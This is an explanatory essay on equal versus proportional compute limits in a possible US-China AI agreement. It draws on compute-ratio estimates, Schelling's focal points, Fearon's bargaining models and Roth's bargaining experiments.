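# Equal or Proportional Limits on AI: Focal Points, Fallbacks and Fairness in a Deal Between Unequal Powers

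## What formulas could limit two unequal AI powers?

If the United States and China agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI), they would have to decide how much each country may have. The United States holds several times as much of the computing power on which advanced AI depends. Equal limits would therefore give China room to catch up, while limits in proportion to current holdings would keep it behind for as long as the deal lasted. No government has offered numerical limits of either kind, but researchers have drafted agreements that would need them, and rivals have faced much the same choice over battleships, nuclear missiles and carbon emissions.

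### Why a deal would limit compute

An AI system like the one behind ChatGPT is made by *training*, a long calculation that adjusts the system's internal numbers until it handles its training data well. Running the finished system takes more calculation every time someone asks it something. *Compute* is the computing power needed for both. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. So a cap on compute would affect both how strong a country's next systems can get and how much work its present ones can do.

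Compute is also the easiest part of AI to count. A trained system is a file that a thief can copy, and better training methods spread through papers and job changes. Chips are physical objects kept in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that such agreements rely largely on control of the hardware. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips already in use are harder to track. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's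 H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones.

A deal could cap a country's total stock of chips, the size of any one data centre, or the computation used in a single training run. The total stock is the simplest to picture, and it is the one analysts have tried to compare between the two countries.

### How far apart are the two powers?

Here the *leader* is the power with more compute and stronger AI, at present the United States, and the *follower* is the other, at present China. Published estimates of the American lead in compute range from about 3:1 to about 16:1. That is a wide range for a number a treaty might have to contain, but much of it comes from what the estimators chose to count.

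The low figure comes from counting chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) at the end of 2025, against 4.6 million in China. But a count gives weak and strong chips the same weight, and CSIS noted that the gap in compute is larger because American chips perform better.

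Analysts usually correct for this by converting every chip into *H100-equivalents*. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes the method, which is to divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 10 quadrillion operations per second, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, and CSIS puts the H100 at 4 quadrillion, so one B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The measure is crude, since a chip's memory and software matter too, but it is much better than simply counting chips.

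In Epoch AI's data from October 2026, the American lead over China is larger by computing power than by number of chips. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Taipei that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it depends more on weaker chips and American export controls restrict what it can buy. The United States can therefore have at most 82% of the chips, a lead of at most about 4.5 to 1. By computing power, its lead is about 7 to 1. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

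Other estimates by computing power are higher. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace fellows Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) put the ratio in April 2026 "somewhere between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1". They define a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, weighted by effectiveness. Epoch AI measures something similar, so the weighting alone can't explain why their range is above 7 to 1. Analysts also have to decide which chips belong to whom.

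Counting by owner gives a much wider gap than counting by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, while five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. That ratio of about 14 to 1 excludes all other American owners, as well as chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. Adding them to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1. Epoch AI's data therefore give a ratio of 7, 9 or 14 to 1, depending on the definition.

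If a treaty counted chips only by location, the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia, would fall under neither side's limit. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put this rented compute at about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. That month, the United States issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies.

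The highest estimate, a US lead of about 16 to 1 in training compute, comes from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The same study found that the best Chinese systems trail the American ones by only about six and a half months, partly because Chinese developers train their models on the output of stronger ones. The lead in compute clearly does not translate into an equally large lead in ability. CSIS similarly argues that, whatever the national totals, China may need only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs.

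China's computing capacity is also poorly known. In April, ChinaTalk estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but claimed confidence only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An older Epoch AI count of known computing clusters gave the United States about three-quarters of the world's capacity in May 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1, though staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) cautioned that the Chinese figures in such data are lower bounds. A ratio of 10 to 1 is a fair round number for working out what the formulas do, but it isn't a measurement that two governments would agree to.

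### The formulas, worked through

A *freeze* holds each side at what it has on an agreed date, which locks in the existing ratio. An *equal ceiling*, also called parity, sets the same maximum for both sides. A *fixed ratio* ties one side's limit to the other's, like the 5 to 3 ratio that the United States and Japan accepted for their battleships in 1922. An *equal percentage cut* takes the same share from each side's holdings. Negotiators could also let both sides add the same number of units. *Headroom* is the difference between what a side holds now and what its limit allows.

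Suppose that the leader holds 100 units of compute and the follower holds 10.

| Formula | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | Who must cut | Who may build | Ratio of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | Nobody | Nobody | 10 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling at 100 | 100 | 100 | Nobody | Follower, 90 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling at 50 | 50 | 50 | Leader, 50 | Follower, 40 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling at 10 | 10 | 10 | Leader, 90 | Nobody | 1 to 1 |
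| Halving both | 50 | 5 | Leader, 50; follower, 5 | Nobody | 10 to 1 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3 | 100 | 60 | Nobody | Follower, 50 | 5 to 3 |
| 20 extra units each | 120 | 30 | Nobody | Both, 20 each | 4 to 1 |

The three equal ceilings set the same ratio between the two powers but have very different effects. At 100, the ceiling stops the leader from growing and does not constrain the follower until it has built 90 more units. At 50, the leader must destroy half of its chips or switch them off under inspection, while the follower can still build. At 10, the leader loses nine-tenths of its stock and the follower stays where it is. Parity fixes the ratio between the limits but not their level, so two governments could agree on parity quickly and still spend years negotiating the number.

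Under either a freeze or an equal ceiling of 100 units, the leader keeps its 100 units and adds no more. The two deals differ only in whether the follower may also build up to 100. If the leader mainly worries about losing chips, it should be nearly indifferent between them, but if it cares about its lead, it should care about little other than this difference.

A side may also be unable to use all the headroom a formula gives it. World sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the follower's stock grew at that pace, it would go from 10 units to 100 in about two and a half years. China might take much longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028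 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027. A Chinese negotiator who won an equal ceiling would therefore want to know whether the United States would still restrict chip sales, because much of the headroom could go unused if it did.

The same growth makes the date of a freeze matter. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported, compared with 72% since 2022. If its share of new chips stays above its share of existing ones, a later freeze locks in a larger American lead. This gives the leader a reason to prolong the talks and the follower a reason to finish them quickly.

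A lead can be measured as a gap as well as a ratio. If one side has 100 units and the other has 10, halving both stocks keeps the ratio at 10 to 1 but shrinks the gap from 90 units to 45. Letting each side add 20 units instead keeps the gap at 90 but lowers the ratio to 4 to 1. Both formulas are equal in a sense, since the first applies the same percentage to each side and the second the same amount, but a negotiator who thinks in gaps will rank them differently from one who thinks in ratios.

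Proportional limits have a different problem. They are undefined until someone chooses what they should be proportional to. Suppose the two sides divide the 110 units they hold between them. If they divide by present holdings, the leader gets 100 and the follower 10. If they divide by the size of their economies, the split is about 66 to 44, because the US economy is roughly one and a half times as large as China's at market exchange rates. If they divide by population, the order of the two powers reverses, with the leader getting 22 and the follower 88, because China has about four times as many people.

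Even a measure that sounds factual, such as present holdings, can be disputed. For every 100 units the leader holds, the follower holds 33 if negotiators count chips as CSIS did, and about 7 if they count what Chinese companies legally own. American policymakers already face this problem because some of them want to set export controls by ratio. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip exports only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's, and Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for about 8 or 9 to 1. The United States could impose either rule on its own exporters without China agreeing to the count, but Phillips-Robins and Tan still expect the count to cause trouble. The Trump administration estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about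 800,000. In a treaty, both sides would have to accept one number, and the number the follower preferred would depend on the deal. A follower that wants a large quota has reason to claim many chips, while one that expects inspectors to seal or destroy a share of whatever it declares has reason to admit to few.

The formula two rivals could settle on depends partly on which options stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that conspicuous outcomes attract agreement when each side has to guess what the other will accept, and an equal split is more conspicuous than a ratio of 8.5 to 1. The formula also depends on what each side expects to get without a deal, since a leader confident of winning an unrestrained race has little reason to scrap half of its chips. Finally, it depends on what each side considers fair. The follower can defend an equal ceiling because it treats two sovereign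 states alike, while the leader can object that a ceiling of 50 makes only one of them destroy anything.

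## Why does an equal split attract agreement?

Two people arguing over how to divide something often settle on an equal split. That is easy to understand when they are in the same position, but it is less clear why two governments that can talk for months would do the same, especially if one holds ten times as much as the other. Schelling's explanation begins with people who can't talk at all.

### Agreement without communication

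Suppose a man loses his wife in a department store and they haven't arranged where to meet. Guessing at her habits doesn't help him much, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place that both of them will recognise as the obvious one. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called such an outcome a focal point and tested the idea with puzzles on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When people could win a prize by naming the same side of a coin as an unseen partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Most of those who had to meet a stranger somewhere in New York City picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. He ran the test in New Haven, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central, so the answer probably depends on who is playing. Out of 41 people who had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 made two piles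 of $50.

Nobody in these puzzles has a reason to prefer one answer over another, so Schelling added a conflict. In one version, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid them the other way round. A mismatch paid nothing, so if everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have won anything. Still, 16 of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players chose heads. The B players who did so accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to choose heads too.

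He also asked pairs of people to each write down a claim on $100 without talking. They would get what they claimed only if the two claims added up to $100 or less. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50.

### Why talking doesn't remove the problem

Schelling argued that negotiators need a shared guess even though they can make offers. Most negotiations have an acceptable range, the outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. Suppose that for compute it runs from 2 to 1 up to 9 to 1 in the leader's favour, and that both sides know this. If the leader demands 9 to 1, the follower knows that the leader would take as little as 2 to 1 rather than lose the deal. But the leader knows that the follower would accept 9 to 1 for the same reason. At every ratio in the range, at least one side would give way if it had to, and the other side knows it. Schelling had already described this situation in *An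 Essay on Bargaining* (1956), writing that there is "no resting place". Each side concedes only if it thinks that the other won't, so the result depends on where each expects the other to stop.

Most ratios are hard to defend as a final offer. If the follower gives up on 5 to 1 and offers 6 to 1, the leader can ask why it shouldn't be 6.5 to 1, and the follower has no good answer, because the only difference is that 6.5 is slightly worse for the follower. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can retreat to 50 and plausibly refuse to move again, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep sliding. He can defend 50 by asking "If not here, where?", and the other side can't name another place that is as easy to recognise. Similarly, a retreating army can stop at a river because both commanders can see that it is the natural place to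 make a stand.

This argument works as long as both sides expect concessions to stop at 50 percent, whether or not that split is fair or reflects their relative strength.

The evidence that focal points matter when people can talk is weaker than the evidence that they matter in the puzzles. Schelling had games in which people couldn't talk, and examples of real negotiations that ended in suspiciously simple numbers. He argued that the two supported each other, because the games proved that expectations can converge on a conspicuous outcome and the real cases suggested that something similar happens when people talk. He accepted that the pull is probably weaker when they talk, and that the focal points may be different. His samples were also small, often fewer than 25 people for each role.

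### Ratios and precedents can be focal points too

Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in a crude division. The parties agree on equal shares, on shares in proportion to some common quantity such as national product or population, or on the shares from an earlier, logically unrelated settlement. In the 1940s, the members of UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency, considered many formulas for sharing its costs and chose a flat 1 percent of each country's national product, so richer countries gave more money. After the Second World War, a few Middle Eastern oil producers agreed on a fifty-fifty split of oil revenue, and others in the region quickly settled on the same terms.

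In one of his puzzles, mentioning people's incomes was enough to move the focal point from an equal split to a proportional one. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to pay $25 in tax between them, and each writes down a share without talking to the other. If the shares add up to less than $25, each must pay the full $25. This is the $100 puzzle with a smaller sum, because one could equally say that each pays $25 and that they get $25 back if they agree on how to divide it. Yet 5 of the 6 people with the higher income and 7 of the 10 with the lower income divided the tax 15 to 10, in proportion to income.

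If the puzzle had described a refund, the same agreement would have given $10 to the richer person and $15 to the poorer one. Probably few people would have thought of dividing a refund in inverse proportion to income.

Schelling then added more facts to the tax puzzle, such as family size and spending habits. Most people in both roles went back to splitting the tax equally. One relevant number had made a proportional split obvious, but with several, no single proportion stood out, and equality was the only simple answer left.

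Either condition could hold for compute. If the two governments accept one set of figures for who holds how much, present holdings could play the same role as income, and limits proportional to them could seem obvious. If they are still arguing about whether the ratio is 3 to 1 or 16 to 1, as published estimates suggest they might be, a proportional limit has no definite value, which favors an equal ceiling.

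### What is special about one to one

An equal split has no close alternative, because any move away from it gives one side less than the other and so changes the kind of deal. A ratio of 5 to 3 lies between 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, and a government that accepted it would have to explain why it didn't get one of those instead.

Negotiators can also write an equal ceiling into a deal without agreeing on how many chips either side has, which is useful because China's capacity is so poorly known. They would still need a count to check compliance, so parity only postpones the argument about numbers.

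An equal split is easy to defend at home, at least for the follower. In his 1956 essay, Schelling described how national representatives can arrange matters so that any small concession brings a charge of appeasement. A Chinese government would be open to that charge if it accepted a limit one-tenth of the American one, but could fully answer it if the limits were equal. The American government would have a harder time, because it would have to explain to Congress why it had given up a lead, and its critics would be objecting to the equal limit itself.

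Parity also treats the parties as equals in status, and Schelling's games suggest that the appeal of an equal split depends on this. In one puzzle, a man loses $16 and another finds it, and the house will confiscate the money unless they agree on a reward. The owner has offered $2, the finder wants half, and a mediator suggests that the finder get $5. All 15 people who played, in either role, took the mediator's number. Schelling argued that the owner and the finder have no compelling claim to equal treatment, so fifty-fifty isn't quite obvious and any other visible suggestion can win. The United States and China are equals as sovereign states but not as owners of chips, and it isn't clear which description their negotiators would have in mind.

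### What equality leaves open

The biggest gap is that parity doesn't set the level of the limits, so either side can still ask "why not a little further?" about any proposed number.

Schelling's work on limited war suggests which levels might stand out. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, and he thought this restraint worked because "no gas" is unambiguous, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), he argued that arms limits reached without a detailed treaty also have to rest on differences of kind, even if the resulting line favours one side or inconveniences both. For this reason, he expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a halt to selected kinds of test.

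Zero is not a plausible limit on compute, since both economies use it. The next most distinctive rule is probably a freeze, under which neither side adds any more. A freeze needs no number and is worded the same for both sides, and Schelling's players also favoured leaving things as they were. In one puzzle, one player had a sheet marked with an X and the other had a blank sheet, and they won money only if exactly one X remained. Of the 22 players with the X, 18 left it alone, and 14 of the 19 with the blank sheet left theirs blank, although that gave the larger prize to the player with the X. By Schelling's criteria, a freeze may be at least as strong a focal point as an equal ceiling, and it would keep the follower behind.

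The parties might settle the level by choosing a round number, but a number that is round in one unit may not be round in another. A cap of one million H100-equivalents is also a cap of four sextillion operations per second, which nobody would think of first. In electricity, it is very roughly one gigawatt.

Agreeing to equal limits leaves open which unit to use, and that choice also affects who gains. On Epoch AI's figures, the average AI chip in the United States has at least one and a half times the computing power of the average chip in China, so a limit of a million chips each would leave the United States with at least 50% more computing power at today's mix of chips. An equal cap on electricity would favour whoever has the more efficient chips. Equal limits per person rather than per country would favour China.

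Finally, the parties can disagree about which principle is the obvious one. Schelling found that a focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. One of his maps had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one. If an equal ceiling, a freeze and shares in proportion to GDP each seem natural to at least one party, they may all fail as focal points.

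### How a side can promote the outcome it wants

Because the focal point depends on how people describe the problem, much of the bargaining can happen before formal talks begin. Schelling gave the example of a committee sharing out costs, where it matters whether its instructions refer to "dues" or "taxes" and whether its staff have prepared tables of national income or of trade balances. A leader that wanted proportional limits on compute would therefore try to get a joint technical body to publish one authoritative count of chips. The leader might also frame the talks around the pace of growth, since equal percentage growth preserves the ratio between the two sides, while a follower would prefer to talk about ceilings.

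A side that can't get its own formula accepted as obvious can still make the other side's formula less obvious. Schelling called this adding "noise", as in the tax puzzle with the extra facts. A Chinese delegation could put population, GDP and electricity supply next to the chip count and question how each is defined. If people behave as they did in the puzzle, this would push the talks toward parity, even though none of the added numbers implies parity.

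A proposal can attract agreement just because it was made first. Schelling had pairs of players try to choose the same one of five letters, which paid each player a different prize. He told them that one of them had already proposed R before the organiser banned further talk. Of the players who had proposed R, 5 of 8 chose it, as did 8 of the 9 on the other side, who had no particular reason to like it. They could not expect to meet on any other letter. Schelling suggested that one-sided announcements between rival powers could work the same way, even if the other side never replied.

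A side can also commit itself to a position it can't abandon. In the 1956 essay, a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can now only take $16,000 or lose the sale. Governments can do something similar through their legislatures, because a negotiator whose position is fixed by law can't be talked out of it. If Congress passed Representative Moolenaar's ten-to-one condition on chip exports, the rule for exporters could also become a conspicuous number that American negotiators had no authority to abandon. Schelling pointed out the danger that both sides will commit themselves at once to positions that can't both be met. If Congress had fixed ten to one and China's leaders had publicly promised never to accept less than equality, no deal would be available.

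### The case that power decides

A simpler explanation of who gets what is that the stronger side gets the terms it prefers. Political scientists have often made this argument about games like the heads-and-tails game, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (Farrell, 2024) describes how Jack Knight used such games to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

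Stephen Krasner applied the idea to international relations in a 1991 article on global communications. He argued that states disagreed about which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, rather than failing to find beneficial deals. Their interests and relative power, he argued, explained the results. No international rules emerged for radio broadcasting and satellite imaging, where power was lopsided and the states disagreed on basic principles. States did create rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, but those rules changed when the balance of power did.

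Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states must first choose one of several possible deals and then enforce it. He models the choice as a *war of attrition* between two states over two deals. Each state prefers a different deal, and both lose something every year they go without one. The first to give up gets the deal it likes less. If neither state knows how much delay hurts the other, the one it hurts less holds out longer and gets the deal it prefers.

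In the version that he solved, the preferred deal is worth 1 a year to a state, the other deal is worth 0, and the yearly cost *c* of having no deal is somewhere between 1 and 2. A state then waits for

$$t(c) = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{c}{2(c-1)}$$

years, where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a state with a cost of 1.2 would hold out for 11 years, one with a cost of 1.5 for about 4 years, and one with a cost of 2 would give in immediately. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the first of the two states gives in after about 3 years on average. That is a model with very high stakes and only two options, so the number shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but the direction is clear. A leader that expects to do well in an unrestrained race pays less for delay and can wait for the formula it wants, however conspicuous the alternative is.

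Equality fares no better in the enforcement stage of the model. Suppose that the benefits of a deal add up to 1 a year, that a cheater gets *a* a year until the other side notices, and that any cheating ends cooperation for good. A state with a share *s* of the benefits and a yearly cost *c* without a deal will keep its word as long as

$$r\Delta \le \ln\frac{a+c}{a-s}$$

where Δ is the time it takes to detect cheating. If the two states have the same cost, the most robust deal is an equal split. If their costs differ, it isn't. Take *a* = 2, with a cost of 0.5 for the leader and 1.5 for the follower. The division that survives the longest delay in detection gives the leader three-quarters of the benefits, and it tolerates a delay about a third longer than an equal split would. These are shares of the benefits, and a state's share of the chips could be quite different.

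Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Equal limits had little appeal for a government that expected its rival to be unable to keep up, even though they were as easy to think of in 1955 as they are now.

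There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation of Schelling. First, power picks a clear winner in Fearon's model only when the costs are private. When both sides know each other's costs, the game has many equilibria, including ones in which either side gives way, and something outside the model has to select among them. Fearon allowed that focal points might speed up agreement. Second, Schelling's argument was about choices within the range both sides would accept. If the leader would rather race than accept one to one, then one to one is outside that range and its prominence is irrelevant. The disagreement is therefore about what happens when both sides would accept any of several formulas.

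### What evidence would tell them apart

A shift in the balance of power can test whether salience or power holds a ratio in place. If salience does, the ratio should survive a moderate shift, because the old number is now also a precedent. If power does, the side that has gained should soon demand new terms, as Krasner found for communications.

Another piece of evidence is how the agreed ratios are distributed. Relative power varies smoothly, so if it alone determined the ratios, there should be treaties at 1.3 to 1 and 2.7 to 1 as well as at 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. But clustering at simple ratios proves little if it comes only from rounding 1.9 up to 2 for convenience, and Schelling conceded that his observation would then be trivial. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which the parties moved far from the ratio their relative strength implied to reach a simple number.

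The UNRRA formula of 1 percent is a good example of a crude focal point, but the United States also preferred it, so either salience or power could explain its adoption. Schelling thought that this added to the example as much as it detracted from it, but a sceptic could reasonably say that a powerful state picked the formula and that its simplicity was a bonus. Cases in which the weaker party got a conspicuous outcome that the stronger one disliked but could have blocked would be much better evidence for salience.

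The length of the talks is another clue. A shared focal point should bring agreement fairly quickly, whereas a war of attrition should drag on, especially when both sides expect the deal to last. SALT I, the 1972 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, seems closer to a war of attrition. According to Fearon, the main obstacles included which missiles to count and what the relative levels should be. We would also expect these disputes if the two sides had different focal points in mind, so SALT I doesn't settle the question.

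The tax puzzle comes closest to a clean test, because changing the description moved people from a proportional split to an equal one while the money at stake stayed the same. But both players faced the same $25 bill if they failed to agree, so neither had much more power than the other. To compare the two explanations, a study would have to vary the consequences of failing to agree separately from how much an outcome stands out. A laboratory experiment can do this, but the history of treaties between rival powers is short, and the two factors rarely change separately in it.

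## What do people settle on when the two sides are unequal?

In Schelling's tax puzzle, adding one fact about incomes changed an equal split into a proportional one. The economist Alvin Roth and his co-authors tested something similar with players who could talk and who played for real money. In their games, two people could be equal in one respect only if they were unequal in another.

### Equal chances or equal money

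In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) had pairs of people divide lottery tickets. The players sent typed messages from separate computer terminals and didn't know who their partner was. A player who got 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a cash prize and otherwise got nothing. If the two hadn't agreed when time ran out, both got nothing.

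In one game, two players divided tickets for a prize of $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. They could split the tickets equally and have the same chance of winning, or give 75 percent to the player with the smaller prize, so that each would win about 94 cents on average.

In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and these pairs split the tickets almost equally. In another eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the player with the smaller prize got about 67 percent of the tickets on average. That is more than two-thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal money, though the results differed widely from pair to pair. When both prizes were $1 and the rules allowed any division of the tickets, equal tickets also meant equal money, and every agreement gave both players the same share.

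According to the standard theory of bargaining, knowing the other player's prize shouldn't have mattered. John Nash had argued in 1950 that two rational bargainers will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose that winning is worth $u_1$ to one player and $u_2$ to the other, and that the first player gets a share $p$ of the tickets. The product is

$$p\,u_1 \times (1-p)\,u_2 = u_1 u_2\,p(1-p)$$

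and it is largest at $p = 1/2$, whatever the prizes are worth. Roth and Malouf used lottery tickets instead of cash so that this prediction would hold even for players who disliked risk.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an older experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs bargained face to face and knew each other's payoffs. Ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth less, so that both made 40 cents. Another ten pairs divided a dollar, and ten more divided a dollar under a rule that one player could get at most 60 cents. All twenty pairs split the dollar equally. The limit made no difference because it was above the 50 cents that player would have accepted anyway.

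Players don't treat every number as grounds for unequal shares. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1981) stated the prizes in chips and told some players how many chips their opponent could win, but not what those chips were worth. According to Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, these players mostly divided the tickets equally, as did players who knew nothing about the other's prize. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), says instead that they equalised their expected earnings in chips, but Roth's account is probably right because he ran the experiment. If so, a joint count of H100-equivalents might do little to justify a ratio unless both governments already care about power in those units.

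For compute, one such clash is between equal chips and equal computing power. If the average American chip is one and a half times as powerful as the average Chinese one, equal computing power would entitle China to three chips for every two American ones. In Roth's experiments, an equal-money split gives more tickets to the player who gains less from each. That doesn't support the idea that the leader should get more because it already has more, which the experiments don't test.

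### Who knew what, and how often talks failed

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, gave one player in each pair a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5. Equal average winnings now required a split of 20 to 80, worth $4 to each player. They varied who knew both prizes. In half of the conditions, the instructions also told both players who would know what. In the other half, neither player knew whether the opponent knew both prizes.

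The agreements clustered around 50–50 and 20–80, more distinctly than in the earlier experiments. The outcome depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. This makes sense because only the $5 player could gain from arguing for equal money, and a $20 player who knew about the smaller prize had no reason to mention it.

A set of Stanford lecture slides, *Nash Bargaining*, gives the share of talks that ended without a deal:

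| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who knew | Players unsure what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

When each player knew what the other knew, talks failed 14 percent of the time if neither could compare the prizes and 17 percent if both could, so having two fair answers to choose from added little to the risk. When the players were unsure what the other knew, talks failed 8 percent of the time if neither could compare the prizes, 26 percent if both could, and 33 percent if only the $5 player could. A $5 player in that position had a good argument for 80 percent of the tickets, but the $20 player could not check it.

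The talks were most likely to fail when there were two fair answers and the facts were in doubt. Both conditions would hold in talks on compute. China's government presumably knows its own stock of chips far better than outsiders do, so American negotiators could reasonably doubt its figures if it based a demand on that stock.

### Experience can make either answer the obvious one

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that both agreements were stable and that players chose between them according to what they expected of each other. They tested this with 30 students, in three groups of ten, who played for prizes of $40 and $10. In the first stage of each game, both players demanded a share of the tickets. If the demands added up to more than 100 percent, each player could repeat the demand or accept the other's offer in the second stage.

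The students played 25 of these games. For the first 15, two of the groups played against a computer without knowing it. In one group, the program steered the students towards equal money by always holding out against the $40 players and giving in to the $10 players when they asked for up to 80 percent. In the other, it steered them towards equal tickets. The third group played only against each other. From the sixteenth game on, everyone played against members of their own group and could see how each opponent had done in games 11 to 15.

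In the last ten games, counting only those that ended in agreement, the $40 players averaged 27 percent of the tickets in the group trained on equal money, 50 percent in the group trained on equal tickets and 43 percent in the untrained group. The differences did not shrink as the students kept playing. In the group trained on equal tickets, 32 of the 41 agreements were exactly 50–50, compared with 8 of 35 in the untrained group.

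The trained groups each failed to agree in 9 of their 50 games, and the untrained group failed in 15 of 50. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction Schelling would expect if a shared precedent helps people agree. *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) reports an experiment that used a similar method to train players on four different solutions to a simple bargaining game.

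### When each side prefers a different obvious answer

In Schelling's version of heads or tails with unequal prizes, most players on both sides still chose heads, but later experimenters got much weaker results. Isoni and colleagues describe a study by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) in which two players who couldn't communicate had to choose the same option, X or Y. When either option paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, giving an expected matching rate of 64 percent. When each option paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, only 52 percent chose X and the expected rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent they would get by tossing coins. Raising the larger payoff to $6 or $10 raised the rate to just under half. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the games with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large, and found that higher stakes didn't improve coordination.

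The result was better when Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) made the game look like bargaining. Two players had bases on opposite sides of a grid, with discs worth money between them. Each player privately claimed discs, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. The discs' positions didn't affect the rules, but they suggested that each player should take the discs nearer their own base.

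When the two discs were worth the same, a layout that hinted at who should take which disc raised players' expected earnings from 47 to 84 percent of the available money. With discs worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of the players claimed the nearer disc, and the hint raised expected earnings from 49 to 65 percent. With discs worth 8 and 3, it raised them from 46 to 51 percent. With discs worth 10 and 1, players could expect 37 percent with the hint and 35 percent without it, too close to count as a difference. So the hint helped less as the split it suggested became more unequal. If governments behave similarly, it would be hard to persuade them to accept the 10 to 1 ratio of a freeze merely because it is the natural place to stop.

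Players may resist an unequal outcome because they dislike getting less, or because a different outcome would give them more. To separate these motives, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng used a game in which the same player got more under every option, so the other player had no better option to hold out for. Pairs agreed more often than when they wanted different options, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. They still agreed less often than when the payoffs were equal, so both motives matter, but conflict over options reduces agreement more. In another experiment with the discs, players followed the hint less often when some of the payoffs were hidden so that they couldn't tell who would gain from the obvious answer.

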